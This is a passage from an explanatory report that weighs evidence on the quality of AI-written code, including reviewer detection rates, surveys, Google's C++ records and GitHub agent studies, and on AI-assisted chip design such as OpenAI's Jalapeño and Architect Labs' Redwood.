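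Detection rates also need to be reported with false-alarm rates, because a reviewer that rejects everything catches every fault. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI reviewer flags 70% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It raises 35 correct warnings and 95 false ones, so nearly three quarters are false. After a few weeks, engineers may start to dismiss the correct warnings too.

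### Larger changes and less attention

Human reviewers have limited attention. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that the size of a change and how widely it is spread over a project affect how much work reviewers have and how many faults they find.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%, to nearly three times as much. If reviewers' total time stayed the same, each line now gets about a third of the attention it used to. Human comments per thousand lines fell, which is consistent with reviewers giving each line less attention. But reviewers may also write fewer comments because the code is tidier,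 and the rate fell even for changes with no sign of AI use.

It isn't clear how many AI-written changes a person reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. Agarwal and colleagues, who looked only at merged pull requests, found that the share of agent-written ones with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same share as for human-written ones.

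These counts depend on who qualifies as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the developer who gave the agent the job was the only person who examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. That developer may have read every line or only glanced at the summary before merging. Agents' code gets more independent review than people's code if these developers count as independent reviewers, but less if they count as authors checking their own work.

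### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A team that doesn't trust one reviewer can add a second. If each reviewer misses a share q of the faults, and the misses are independent, the share that both miss is q². For two reviewers who each miss 30%, that is

0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

If two reviewers each miss 30% of faults, independently of each other, about nine faults in 100 will get past both. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 30 get through.

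Real pairs of reviewers probably fall in between, even if they never influence each other, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose half the faults are obvious, so both reviewers always find them, and each reviewer independently misses 60% of the rest. Each still misses 30% overall. Together they miss 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 18%, which is twice the 9% they would miss if their misses were independent across all faults.

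AI reviewers have further reasons to make the same mistakes. When a model reviews a change written by a related model, both may have learned the same bad habit from similar training data. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, agents that reviewed their own vulnerable programs missed the flaw about 30% of the time. A second copy of the same agent could well miss many of the same flaws, so the 9% figure would be too optimistic.

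*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) raises the same concern but can't measure the overlap, because GitHub's records don't show which model did the work or which faults the code contained. It proposes planting known faults in realistic pull requests, then comparing reviewers that use the same model that wrote the code, a related model and an independent one. The researchers would also count false alarms, which usually increase as reviewers are added. If two independent reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of sound changes, together they will flag 19%.

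Choosing a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but it wouldn't have helped at Pearl, because any reviewer who saw only the code would have lacked the same fact. Giving one reviewer the contract would have been more useful than adding three reviewers without it.

### What developers report

Surveys reach far more people than trials do. The largest recent one is *AI Coding Agents* (2026) from JetBrains, which sells programming tools. It covers more than 15,000 professional developers, surveyed from May to July 2026, of whom 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains set quotas for each region and weighted the answers to correct for differences such as how familiar people were with its products. The usage figures are fairly trustworthy because most people can say accurately whether they use an agent every day.

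Developers find it hard to estimate how much of their code agents write. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), respondents' answers averaged 47% for code written by agents, 38% for code they wrote with some AI assistance, and 27% for code they wrote entirely by hand. These add up to 112%, partly because respondents chose ranges and JetBrains used the midpoints. A developer whose true shares are 90%, 5% and 5% would choose 81–99% once and 1–20% twice, which JetBrains would record as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, or 111% in total. JetBrains also acknowledges that the answers may be inaccurate.

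In *Agents on a leash* (2026), the programming site Stack Overflow reports that 60% of respondents to its survey blocked agents from making system changes without approval. The survey doesn't show how carefully people read a change before they approve it.

### What managers report

Several companies that sell tools for dealing with faulty code have surveyed managers about the problem. CloudBees, which sells software for testing and releasing code, paid the research agency TrendCandy to question 213 technology leaders at large companies. 81% of them reported more production issues (problems in software already in use) because of AI-generated code. CloudBees' headline, *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026), calls these issues "failures", which makes them sound worse. In the same survey, 92% were confident about shipping AI-written code,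 according to TechTarget, and 93% reported productivity gains, according to *CloudBees survey surfaces increase in production issues attributable to AI* (2026).

These answers are compatible. A company that ships three times as much code with the same rate of faults will have three times as many production issues, and its managers may still think the trade worthwhile. The survey counts managers who noticed an increase, not faults per change, so it can't show whether the code got worse. CloudBees (2026) gives a margin of error of 8 percentage points, which covers chance variation in who answered, but not bias in how TrendCandy found its respondents or managers wrongly blaming AI for faults.

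Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies with complex, critical software. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% said their organisation had had at least one incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. A large company with complex software might well have had an incident in that time without AI, so the figure needs a comparison with human-written code. A more useful finding is that 79% said their releases were no faster than before AI. Their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 writing code, though these figures also came from managers.

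Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* reports a New Relic study's finding that AI-generated code causes nearly twice as many critical problems in use as human-written code that colleagues have reviewed. The leaders surveyed nevertheless rated AI code higher in quality when it was submitted, and most said their teams often shipped it without checking every line.

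That could explain the gap, since code that reads well may get a quicker review. But the comparison is unfair if colleagues reviewed the human code but not much of the AI code, because the missing reviews could account for some of the extra problems. Help Net Security doesn't report the sample size, how New Relic chose the respondents, or whether "nearly twice" comes from measured incidents or managers' estimates. New Relic sells software that monitors programs in use, and almost all the respondents called such monitoring essential for AI-written code.

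Respondents with nothing to sell can still misjudge AI's effects. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more valuable AI had made their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, and the median estimate for speed was 3 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be overrepresented. METR examined seven people who had claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could inspect the published work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

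## AI-written code observed in companies and public repositories

A trial covers at most a few hundred people, and a survey depends on what respondents remember or believe. Companies and public repositories keep records of ordinary work, including reviewers' objections and reverted changes. If the records show which parts a model wrote, researchers can compare AI-written code with human-written code in real use.

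### How much new code AI writes

AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code in October 2024, according to *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI* (McKenna, 2024). In *Cloud Next '26*, Google's CEO put the share at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn (Pichai, 2026). He said that engineers approve this code, but did not say whether the company measures the share by characters, lines or whole changes.

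The reported share of AI-written code can vary greatly with the unit counted. If an agent writes one change of 400 lines and a developer writes four changes of 25 lines each, AI wrote 80% of the lines but only 20% of the changes. If the developer also accepted one short AI suggestion in each of the four, all five changes are "AI-assisted". A company could also count every suggestion its programmers accept, including those they rewrite before submitting.

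*Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* (Thubron) and *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (Jacobs) list figures from other companies. Few of these companies count the same thing. The Anthropic figure below comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

| Company | AI share | What the company counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chime | 84% | Shipped code developed with AI assistance |
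| Anthropic | over 80% | Lines merged into production |
| Google | 75% | New code, unit not stated |
| Snap | at least 65% | New code, unit not stated |
| Meta | 55% (a target for late 2025) | Changes made with an agent's help, in certain groups |
| Microsoft | 20–30% (April 2025) | Code in some projects |

Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more because they include scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be too low, since the company's tracking misses some of the lines Claude wrote and the total includes code that ordinary programs generated.

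AI's share of code also doesn't measure how much code is written. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, the other 20% is 1.6 times the engineer's earlier output. Some of that 20% is Claude's untracked work, but AI's share can clearly rise because AI adds code, even if people write no less. Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

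By October 2026, Sundar Pichai was calling Google's figure of 75% AI-generated new code "meaningless" because AI now influences all the code the company works on, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Nobody has measured the AI-generated share of code across the whole industry, but EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* cites a survey whose respondents estimated the share at 42% of their own code in 2025.

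### Google's records of a year of C++

The most detailed company data appeared in August 2026 in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026) describe their setting only as a large enterprise, but they work at Google. The company's tools record where each byte comes from as the programmer works, so the researchers didn't have to guess who wrote the code from its style. The source can be a person's typing or an AI feature, such as line completion or an agent.

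Many lines are written partly by a model and partly by a developer. If the model writes 30 characters of a 40-character line and the developer types the other 10, the line's AI share is 75%. When a tool later reports a problem on that line, the researchers add 0.75 to the AI count and 0.25 to the human count.

The records cover 3.52 million changes in all programming languages between April 2025 and April 2026. Over that year, the AI share of code with known authorship rose from 29% to 69%, which makes Pichai's figure of 75% believable. Counting by bytes or by changes gave similar results. In C++, the AI share reached 63% of bytes, and AI had written most of the code in 60% of changes.

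The comparisons of quality use only C++, a language common in software that has to run fast. They draw on about 350,000 changes and 10.46 million lines. These are the rates for AI-written changes divided by the rates for human-written ones:

| Measure | AI relative to human |
|---|---|
| Review threads that block the change until someone resolves them | 1.92 |
| All review comments | 1.39 |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 |
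| Time to merge | 1.19 |
| Build failures | about 1.3 |
| Errors found by sanitizers, which watch a running program for faults such as misuse of memory | about 1.3 |
| Reverts | about 0.9 |

A build turns source code into a working program, and it fails if, for example, the code doesn't compile. In their summary, Tran and colleagues call the build failure rate "comparable" to that of human-written code. That is hard to reconcile with their figure of about 1.3, or with their remark that AI-written code was consistently less stable at this stage.

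The AI-written changes were also much larger, with a median of 89 lines compared with 33. Larger changes give reviewers more to object to and leave more room for bugs. The review ratios aren't adjusted for size, so they don't show that AI-written code is worse per line, and reviewers may even have raised fewer objections per line. But reviewing a whole AI-written change still took more work.

Tran and colleagues also tracked how much computing the finished functions used. They measured each function's share of its whole application's use, setting the share at the start of the year to 1. By early 2026, the share had grown to about 1.31 for functions written mostly by AI and about 1.25 for those written mostly by people, so the AI figure was about 5% higher. For memory, the figures were nearly 1.36 and 1.25, a difference the paper rounds to 8%.

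In the paper's abstract, this is a 5–8% increase in the use of computing resources, which is easy to misread because the researchers didn't compare AI-written and human-written versions of the same function. They matched the groups by how much editing the functions received, but not by what the functions did. If programmers used AI more for new features, and those features became popular, the AI group's share would have grown for reasons unrelated to the quality of its code.

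### Correct but wasteful code

The static analysis suggests a more likely cause. Per thousand lines, AI-written C++ had 23% more efficiency warnings and 8% more maintainability warnings than human-written C++, but 6% fewer warnings about correctness and safety.

Two types of warning accounted for 82% of the excess. One concerns dependencies between files, such as a file that includes others it doesn't need. The other concerns unnecessary copying. When one part of a C++ program passes a list of a million entries to another, it can copy every entry or hand over the existing list, which programmers call a move. Functional tests pass either way because the result is the same, but copying takes more time and memory. AI-written code had 39% more warnings about unnecessary copying.

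The AI-written code also contained about twice as many loops as human code and used the standard library, a collection of ready-made and heavily optimised functions, much less. The paper's table puts library use at about 0.4 times the human rate, or 60% less, while the text gives 30–40% less. A model that writes its own loop to search a list may produce correct code that runs more slowly than the library's version.

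More review didn't seem to solve this. Tran and colleagues looked for a link between the amount of review a change received and whether inefficient AI-written code survived it, and found no clear one. They therefore tried to prevent the problem with better prompts. They took 50 existing functions, each with at least one efficiency warning, deleted the code inside and had an agent write it again. They did this three times with each of three prompts:

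| Version | Warnings per function | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Original function | 1.28 | – |
| Basic prompt | 1.26 | 0.294 |
| Prompt with general feedback | 1.22 | 0.342 |
| Prompt naming the specific problems to avoid | 1.12 | 0.385 |

The most specific prompt produced 11% fewer warnings than the basic one and raised the efficiency score by 31%. Tran and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses come largely from poor prompts and default settings rather than limits of the models, but the scores suggest a more modest conclusion. A rewritten function scored 1 if it was more efficient than the original, 0.5 if it was about the same and 0 if it was less efficient. Even the best prompt averaged below 0.5, which means that more functions got worse than got better, although the original code was already known to have efficiency problems.

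The researchers couldn't separate the results by model, and their year of records covers both early completion tools and much more capable agents. Current models may therefore write more efficient C++ than these averages suggest.

### What a low revert rate means

The lower revert rate is the most encouraging result for AI in the Google study, but it doesn't mean that Google had fewer reverts. The number of reverts is the number of changes multiplied by the share that someone reverts. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 2% of them, or 20. With AI it merges 2,000 changes, and the revert rate falls to 0.9 times its old level, or 1.8%. The team now has 36 reverts:

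2 × 0.9 = 1.8 times as many

If the number of changes doubles, the revert rate has to fall by half to keep the number of reverts constant. In some places, the number of changes has much more than doubled. Anthropic notes that programmers and agents made about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in 2025 and were making 275 million a week by mid-2026.

Newer figures from Google may be better. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports Pichai's statement that in the four weeks after Google launched its Argon model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and rollbacks (Google's word for reverts) fell by a third. If he meant the number of rollbacks, then rollbacks per change roughly halved, because 0.67/1.3 is about 0.5. If he meant the rate, the number fell by about 13%. Either would be an improvement, but four weeks is too short to catch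 faults that take months to surface, and other things may have changed at the same time.

A revert also requires more than a fault. Someone has to merge the faulty change, someone has to notice the fault, and the team has to undo the change instead of writing a correction. The revert rate is the product of three shares:

revert rate = faulty changes merged × faults noticed × noticed faults undone

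AI-written changes can have more faults than human-written ones and still be reverted less often. Suppose 10% of human-written changes are faulty when merged, the team notices half of the faults, and it reverts 40% of the changes where it notices one. The revert rate is 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2%. For AI-written changes, suppose 12% are faulty, the team notices 40% of the faults, and it reverts 37.5% of the changes where it notices one. The rate is 0.12 × 0.4 × 0.375, or 1.8%, which gives the same ratio of 0.9 that Google found. The percentages in this example are invented, but the differences are plausible, because larger changes are harder to revert once other code depends on them, and teams don't revert changes for inefficiencies they haven't noticed.

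A low revert rate can also come from good filtering. At Google, AI-written changes failed more builds and met more objections before merging. Those checks probably stopped faulty changes that would otherwise have been merged and later reverted, so a company with weaker checks could see a higher revert rate with the same models. Automated review adds another filter. Anthropic ran its AI reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, but the article doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

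So Google's 0.9 figure is good evidence that AI-written code that has passed Google's checks rarely breaks things badly enough for engineers to undo it, but much weaker evidence about the code models produce before those checks.

### Pull requests in public projects

Public repositories let researchers compare several agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, published in September 2026, Kraishan collected 37,623 pull requests from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks). Five commercial agents opened 33,596 of them and people opened the rest, all between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan then checked what happened to the merged ones over the next 90 days:

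| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |

The last column covers all pull requests, including unmerged ones. Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. The gap between those two is larger than any gap between people and agents as a group, so an average for "AI code" would hide it. All these agents now run on much newer models, so the ranking may no longer hold.

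The ranking may not reflect the quality of the agents even in 2025, because nobody assigned the tasks at random. Suppose people's changes lead to reverts 2% of the time on routine tasks and 10% of the time on hard ones, and an agent does worse on both, at 3% and 12%. If people spend 60% of their changes on hard tasks and give the agent mostly routine ones, the overall rates are

people: 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%
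agent: 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.8%

The agent looks safer only because it had easier work. Task difficulty confounds the comparison because it affects both who does the work and how it turns out. Review can also confound it if maintainers examine some contributors' changes more strictly than others'. Researchers usually address this by comparing changes of similar size from the same project and month, as the Google team partly did. But that adjusts only for what is in the records, which rarely include how hard a task was.

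Kraishan took all the human pull requests from 810 projects where agents were also active, but fewer than a third of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. The main comparison between humans and agents therefore also reflects differences between projects. To find reverts, Kraishan searched the history of the file that each pull request changed most for commit messages that look like reverts. This rough method misses code that was rewritten without such a message and, as described, could count a revert of someone else's change to the same file.

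Kraishan measured later maintenance by dividing the number of follow-up commits to a file by the size of the original pull request. Claude Code did best by far on this measure, with a median of 0.5 follow-ups per 100 lines compared with 5.3 for people. Most of this apparent advantage comes from the size of its pull requests, which were nearly ten times as long as people's but had almost the same number of follow-up commits.

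Kraishan also searched the added code for risky patterns, such as passwords written directly into a program. These patterns appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. The results don't necessarily contradict the experiments in which agents wrote insecure code for most tasks, because a pattern search finds only flaws visible in a single line. It can't detect a missing permission check, one of the flaws agents produced most often in those experiments.

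### Agents that leave no trace

All these comparisons depend on knowing which code an agent wrote. Outside companies like Google, researchers usually have to infer this from traces. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace: the agent's own account, a standard phrase in the commit message, a tag after the developer's name, and a configuration file containing instructions for the agent on how to work on the project.

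Detecting the use of AI coding tools requires looking for more than one kind of trace. In data up to October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code using every applicable detection method. The usual method, searching only for Claude Code's account, found 28,154, or 3.3%. Even the larger number is a minimum, because developers can remove the standard phrase that identifies these commits. In an earlier snapshot, Cursor had left configuration files in 28,909 projects but no identifiable commits.

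Which agents researchers find also depends on whether they count pull requests or commits. Codex opened more pull requests than any other agent but was nearly absent from the commit records, and a census based on pull requests would miss 79% of the projects whose commits show the use of Claude Code. This explains why Kraishan had only 459 pull requests from Claude Code. Agents that work through pull requests seem to mostly add features, while those that work inside a developer's editor seem to mostly do maintenance.

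Hidden AI use also means that some AI-written changes are counted as human. Suppose people's own changes have a revert rate of 12% and AI-written ones 6%, but a third of the changes labeled human are AI-written. The measured human rate is then 10%, and the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4. If AI-written code were worse than human code, the same mislabeling would also make the difference look smaller than it is. Google's records avoid most of this problem because its tools record the author while the code is being written.

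### How long AI-written lines last

Some researchers measure how long a line of code survives in a project before someone changes or deletes it, instead of measuring reverts. The results conflict. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites one study in which human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent tested, and another in which human and agent lines lasted about equally long but agents' code needed more corrections. Earlier work by Rahman and colleagues had found that agents' lines lasted longer.

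To find out why, they analysed one set of code in many ways. They followed 854,139 lines, which 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 projects, for at least five months. They used a hazard ratio to compare the rates at which agent-written and human-written lines change. A ratio of 0.8 means that if 10 of every 1,000 surviving human-written lines change in a given week, about 8 of every 1,000 surviving agent-written lines do. A ratio above 1 means that the agents' lines change sooner.

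They identified nine choices that any such study has to make, and some matter a great deal:

- **Which files to include.** Projects often contain copies of other people's code, which programmers replace in bulk. In this data, 34% of the human-written lines were in folders of copied or automatically generated code, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. Including those folders raised the share of human-written lines that changed from 30% to 50% and left the agents' share at 23%.
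- **How much each line counts.** The largest human pull request added more than 34,000 lines outside those folders. If every line counts equally, a few such giants dominate the result. In the earlier work, agents' lines lasted significantly longer only when every pull request had the same weight.
- **How to calculate the uncertainty.** When someone replaces a folder of 10,000 lines, that is one decision, not 10,000 independent events. A method that treats the lines as independent will report far too much confidence.
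- **How to decide why a line changed.** One simple program classified commits by keywords, including "auth" for security work. It also matched "Co-authored-by", a phrase that agents add to their commits, and so made agents' code appear to need much more preventive work than it did.

Rahman and colleagues combined the choices into 88 analyses, half for Devin and half for agents that work under closer human direction, mostly Copilot. For the directed agents, the size of the effect varied across analyses, but its direction rarely changed. Their code lasted longer than people's in more of the analyses than chance would explain, and it changed sooner only when the researchers tracked blocks of lines by line number.

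Whether Devin's code appeared to change sooner depended on how the researchers analyzed it, which a reader of any single analysis could not have known. When they compared code across projects and treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that it changed sooner. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. When they compared code only within the same project, no analysis found a difference.

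Even a reliable figure for how long code survives is hard to interpret. A line may last because it is correct, because nobody uses it, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it. It may also change for a good reason, such as a new feature. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat changes as neutral. Their results are best read as evidence against the specific fear that teams quickly discard agents' code.

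### Why managers report more trouble

These records look better for AI than the technology leaders' reports do. Most leaders in the CloudBees survey reported more production issues because of AI-generated code, whereas Google's engineers reverted AI-written changes slightly less often than human-written ones. Both can be true, because the leaders were reporting the total number of issues, while Google measured the share of changes that were reverted.

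Differences in checking might explain why New Relic found nearly twice as many critical problems from AI-generated code. Google's engineers approve AI-written code before it enters the product, whereas most leaders in New Relic's survey admitted to less thorough checks. New Relic's respondents rated AI code higher than human code at submission, but Google's reviewers raised nearly twice as many blocking objections to AI-written changes. Google's records are more trustworthy here than general impressions, though some of the objections arose because the AI-written changes were larger.

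The surveys cover serious faults that these records can miss, since such a fault may lead to an urgent correction instead of a revert and so not count in the revert rate. Google could check for these faults by linking its authorship records to its production incidents and comparing changes of similar size and difficulty, but Tran and colleagues report no incident rates.

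## Makers' reports of chips and networks built or run with AI

Google could compare AI-written and human-written C++ because its tools log who wrote each byte. Chip makers and network operators seldom publish anything as detailed. Outsiders mostly learn how these companies use AI from announcements, conference talks and interviews, where the company decides what to report and what to compare it with.

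One of the fullest accounts of a manufactured chip describes Jalapeño, which OpenAI designed for inference, or running trained language models. OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June, and three of its staff described it in August at Hot Chips, a conference on processors.

### Who did what on Jalapeño

Engineers chose the architecture and kept it fairly conservative. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that the team avoided newer techniques such as stacking chips in three dimensions. An OpenAI team that averaged fewer than 100 people designed the processing cores, the memory system and the network between chips, according to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026). Broadcom, an established chip company, mainly handled the physical design (turning the logic into a layout) and manufacturing. It also brought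 expertise in connectivity, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). Celestica worked on the boards and racks.

The models helped most with the RTL. The team wrote more than half of the core in XLS, an open-source system that began at Google. XLS lets engineers describe hardware in something close to an ordinary programming language and compiles the description into Verilog. OpenAI's Chris Leary said that AI was much better at things that looked like software, as XLS code does. AI contributed far less to the physical design, which still depended largely on Broadcom and human engineers, according to Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* (2026).

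The models improved a lot during the project. The team started with models such as o3 and ended with internal ones, some of them specialised in chip design. By the end, according to Infobae, precursors of GPT-6 Astra could work directly on Verilog and were close to running some design tools on their own.

OpenAI credits AI with speeding up verification too, but it hasn't said publicly how many bugs the models found or missed. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the team made major changes up to the day it froze the RTL. Each late change can invalidate earlier checks, so a team can safely make them only if it can repeat the checks quickly. The late changes are therefore some evidence that the checking was fast, but not that it was thorough.

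OpenAI used the standard EDA tools for signoff, and Ho said there was "no real alternative today". Signoff checks timing and signal integrity (whether wires disturb each other), so it can catch a layout that is too slow, whether a person or an AI designed it. Signoff won't catch a circuit that reliably computes the wrong thing, an error that the earlier verification is meant to find.

### What "nine months" counts

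OpenAI's announcement gives nine months as the time from "initial design to manufacturing tape-out", and a summary at the top of the same page stretches this to "from design to production". The Hot Chips talk was more precise. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), work on the RTL began in February 2025 and tape-out followed in November. Other sources use different starting and finishing points:

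| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring for the team, mid-2024 | Tape-out, November 2025 | about 16 months |
| Initial architecture, late 2024 | First chips, May 2026 | under 20 months |
| First RTL, February 2025 | Tape-out, November 2025 | 9 months |
| Tape-out, November 2025 | First chips, May 2026 | 6 months |

The 16-month figure comes from Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. (Tom's Hardware quotes Ho as saying the work started in November 2025. That was the month of tape-out, so 2024 seems more likely.)

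A good deal of design work must have come before the first RTL. TechCentral's *OpenAI readies its own silicon to challenge Nvidia* (February 2025) already reported that OpenAI planned to finalise its chip design within a few months.

Ho compares Jalapeño with an "old baseline" of 18 months to two years, so the time saved depends on where that baseline starts. If it also runs from first RTL to tape-out, OpenAI cut the time by at least half. If it runs from the formation of a team, Jalapeño's comparable time is 16 months, and OpenAI cut the time by between a tenth and a third.

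The timeline doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because OpenAI also had plenty of money, skilled engineers and no older products to stay compatible with. Shan and colleagues take the speed as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also partly credit the money, the people and some pragmatic decisions. Ho doesn't promise that other chips will take nine months, only that they should take less time than they would without AI. That seems a reasonable reading of one project with no comparison group.

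### What the reported gains measure

OpenAI has published several impressive figures for Jalapeño, and they measure very different things:

| Reported gain | Applies to | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 56%, 21% and 10% improvements | A multiplier, a dot-product block and an accumulator | Human baseline designs |
| 10% and 8% less area | The matrix and SIMD units | Human baseline designs |
| From 0.31% to 88.94% of the chip's theoretical limit | One piece of software for the chip | The same software about 40 hours earlier |
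| 1.5 to 1.8 times faster | Selected software blocks for one model | Versions written by human experts |
| 1.5 to 1.9 times more work per watt at peak | The chip, running three models | Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 |

**Arithmetic circuits.** An AI processor spends much of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the products, which is the job of a dot-product block. An accumulator keeps a running total, and a SIMD unit applies one operation to many numbers at once. The 56% figure is for a multiplier that handles 16-bit numbers in BF16 format. OpenAI describes it as an improvement in power, performance and area, but reports of the talk don't break the figure down among the three. Shan and colleagues add that OpenAI didn't specify the conditions, such as voltage and temperature, behind its comparisons.

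The area figures are easier to interpret. If the matrix units take up 30% of a chip (an invented figure), making them 10% smaller frees 3% of the chip. Even a saving that small can be valuable. OpenAI said that AI optimisation made some circuitry fit into a space that would otherwise have been too small.

Small arithmetic circuits suit this kind of search because a program can check the results thoroughly. A BF16 multiplier takes two 16-bit inputs, so a computer can test all 2³² possible pairs, or about 4.3 billion.

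Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said human designers could have come up with all of the chip optimisations that the company's models found, according to Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. He said that when experts looked at one, they would find it was already on their list, but behind about 20 other things that would have taken another month.

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a chip, such as the attention step in a language model. The team began with kernels that gave the right answers slowly, then had an AI system speed them up. Performance rose from 0.31% to 88.94% of the theoretical limit, a factor of almost 290, but any competent optimisation would have produced a large multiple from such a low starting point.

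The comparison with experts' kernels is more informative. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) states that the gain of 1.5 to 1.8 times covers only selected blocks of GPT-OSS, one of its open models. If those blocks take up a share f of the running time and become s times faster, the whole model speeds up by

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If the blocks account for 60% of the model's running time and run 1.6 times faster, the whole model runs about 1.3 times faster (1/(0.4 + 0.6/1.6) ≈ 1.29).

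Shan and colleagues say that some of these kernels run to about 3,000 lines and that OpenAI checks them with correctness tests and its own sanitizer. They also confirmed that models running on Jalapeño scored about as well on a set of school maths problems as the same models on Nvidia chips. That comparison would expose a badly broken kernel but could easily miss a rare error.

The comparison with Nvidia's chips tests Jalapeño as a whole product. It can't show whether AI improved the design, because nobody built a version of Jalapeño without AI. Each figure is a chip's output divided by its rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for the Nvidia chips.

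The result also depends on how the Nvidia chips are run. On DeepSeek R1, an open model, Jalapeño did 1.7 times as much work per watt as the GB300 and responded 3.6 times faster when both chips produced one token at a time. When the GB300 used a standard technique for predicting several tokens at once, Jalapeño's lead fell to 1.5 times in work per watt and 2.2 times in response speed.

Shan and colleagues watched the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the numbers. They think Nvidia's newer Rubin is a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as Jalapeño. In their analysis, Jalapeño still did more work per watt than Rubin. They also note that the tests used single requests of a fixed size, which are easier to tune for than the long, many-step sessions that agents produce.

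### The second revision and the usual success rate

All these measurements come from the first version of the chip, A0. OpenAI already had a second version, B0, at the factory in August 2026. B0 delivers about 25% more performance per watt, according to Shan and colleagues, and gives engineers a much better record of what the chip does as it runs.

Tom's Hardware suggests that such a large gain may point to oversights in A0, and says outsiders can't tell whether AI or people were responsible for them. Shan and colleagues describe the changes only as optimisations. Still, the first chips worked unusually soon, running OpenAI's Codex in the same month they arrived.

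A second manufacturing run is normal. The 5% rate of first-silicon success in the Siemens EDA survey is a useful baseline for claims about AI-designed chips, but it would take many projects, not one, to show whether AI raises or lowers that rate. Each company would also have to state in advance what it would count as success, because a working laboratory sample is much easier to achieve than a chip that goes into mass production unchanged.

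There is also little evidence yet about how reliable Jalapeño is in service. OpenAI planned to begin installing it by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expected most of the chips to be produced near the end of 2027.

### Redwood, a design without a factory run

In August 2026 the start-up Architect Labs presented Redwood, a processor for running AI models. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company says its AI then generated the RTL, verified it and wrote the firmware (the basic software built into a device), all in under two weeks. Redwood can run models with more than a billion parameters.

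As of September 2026, Architect Labs had not taped Redwood out. It runs on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reprogram after manufacture. Running it this way shows that the logic works on real inputs, and is far faster than using a simulator, but it doesn't test whether Redwood's own layout would meet its timing or the factory's rules. Engineers can fix a bug on the FPGA by loading a corrected design, while the same bug in a finished chip could require a re-spin.

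Architect Labs also says that Redwood delivers 3.4 times the performance per watt of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. Tom's Hardware points out that this figure is a projection for a version made in a Samsung factory. That version does not exist, so nobody has measured its performance.

It is unclear how independent the verification was, because AI both wrote the logic and checked it. Having two people write the specification is a safeguard only if someone also checks that the tests follow from it.

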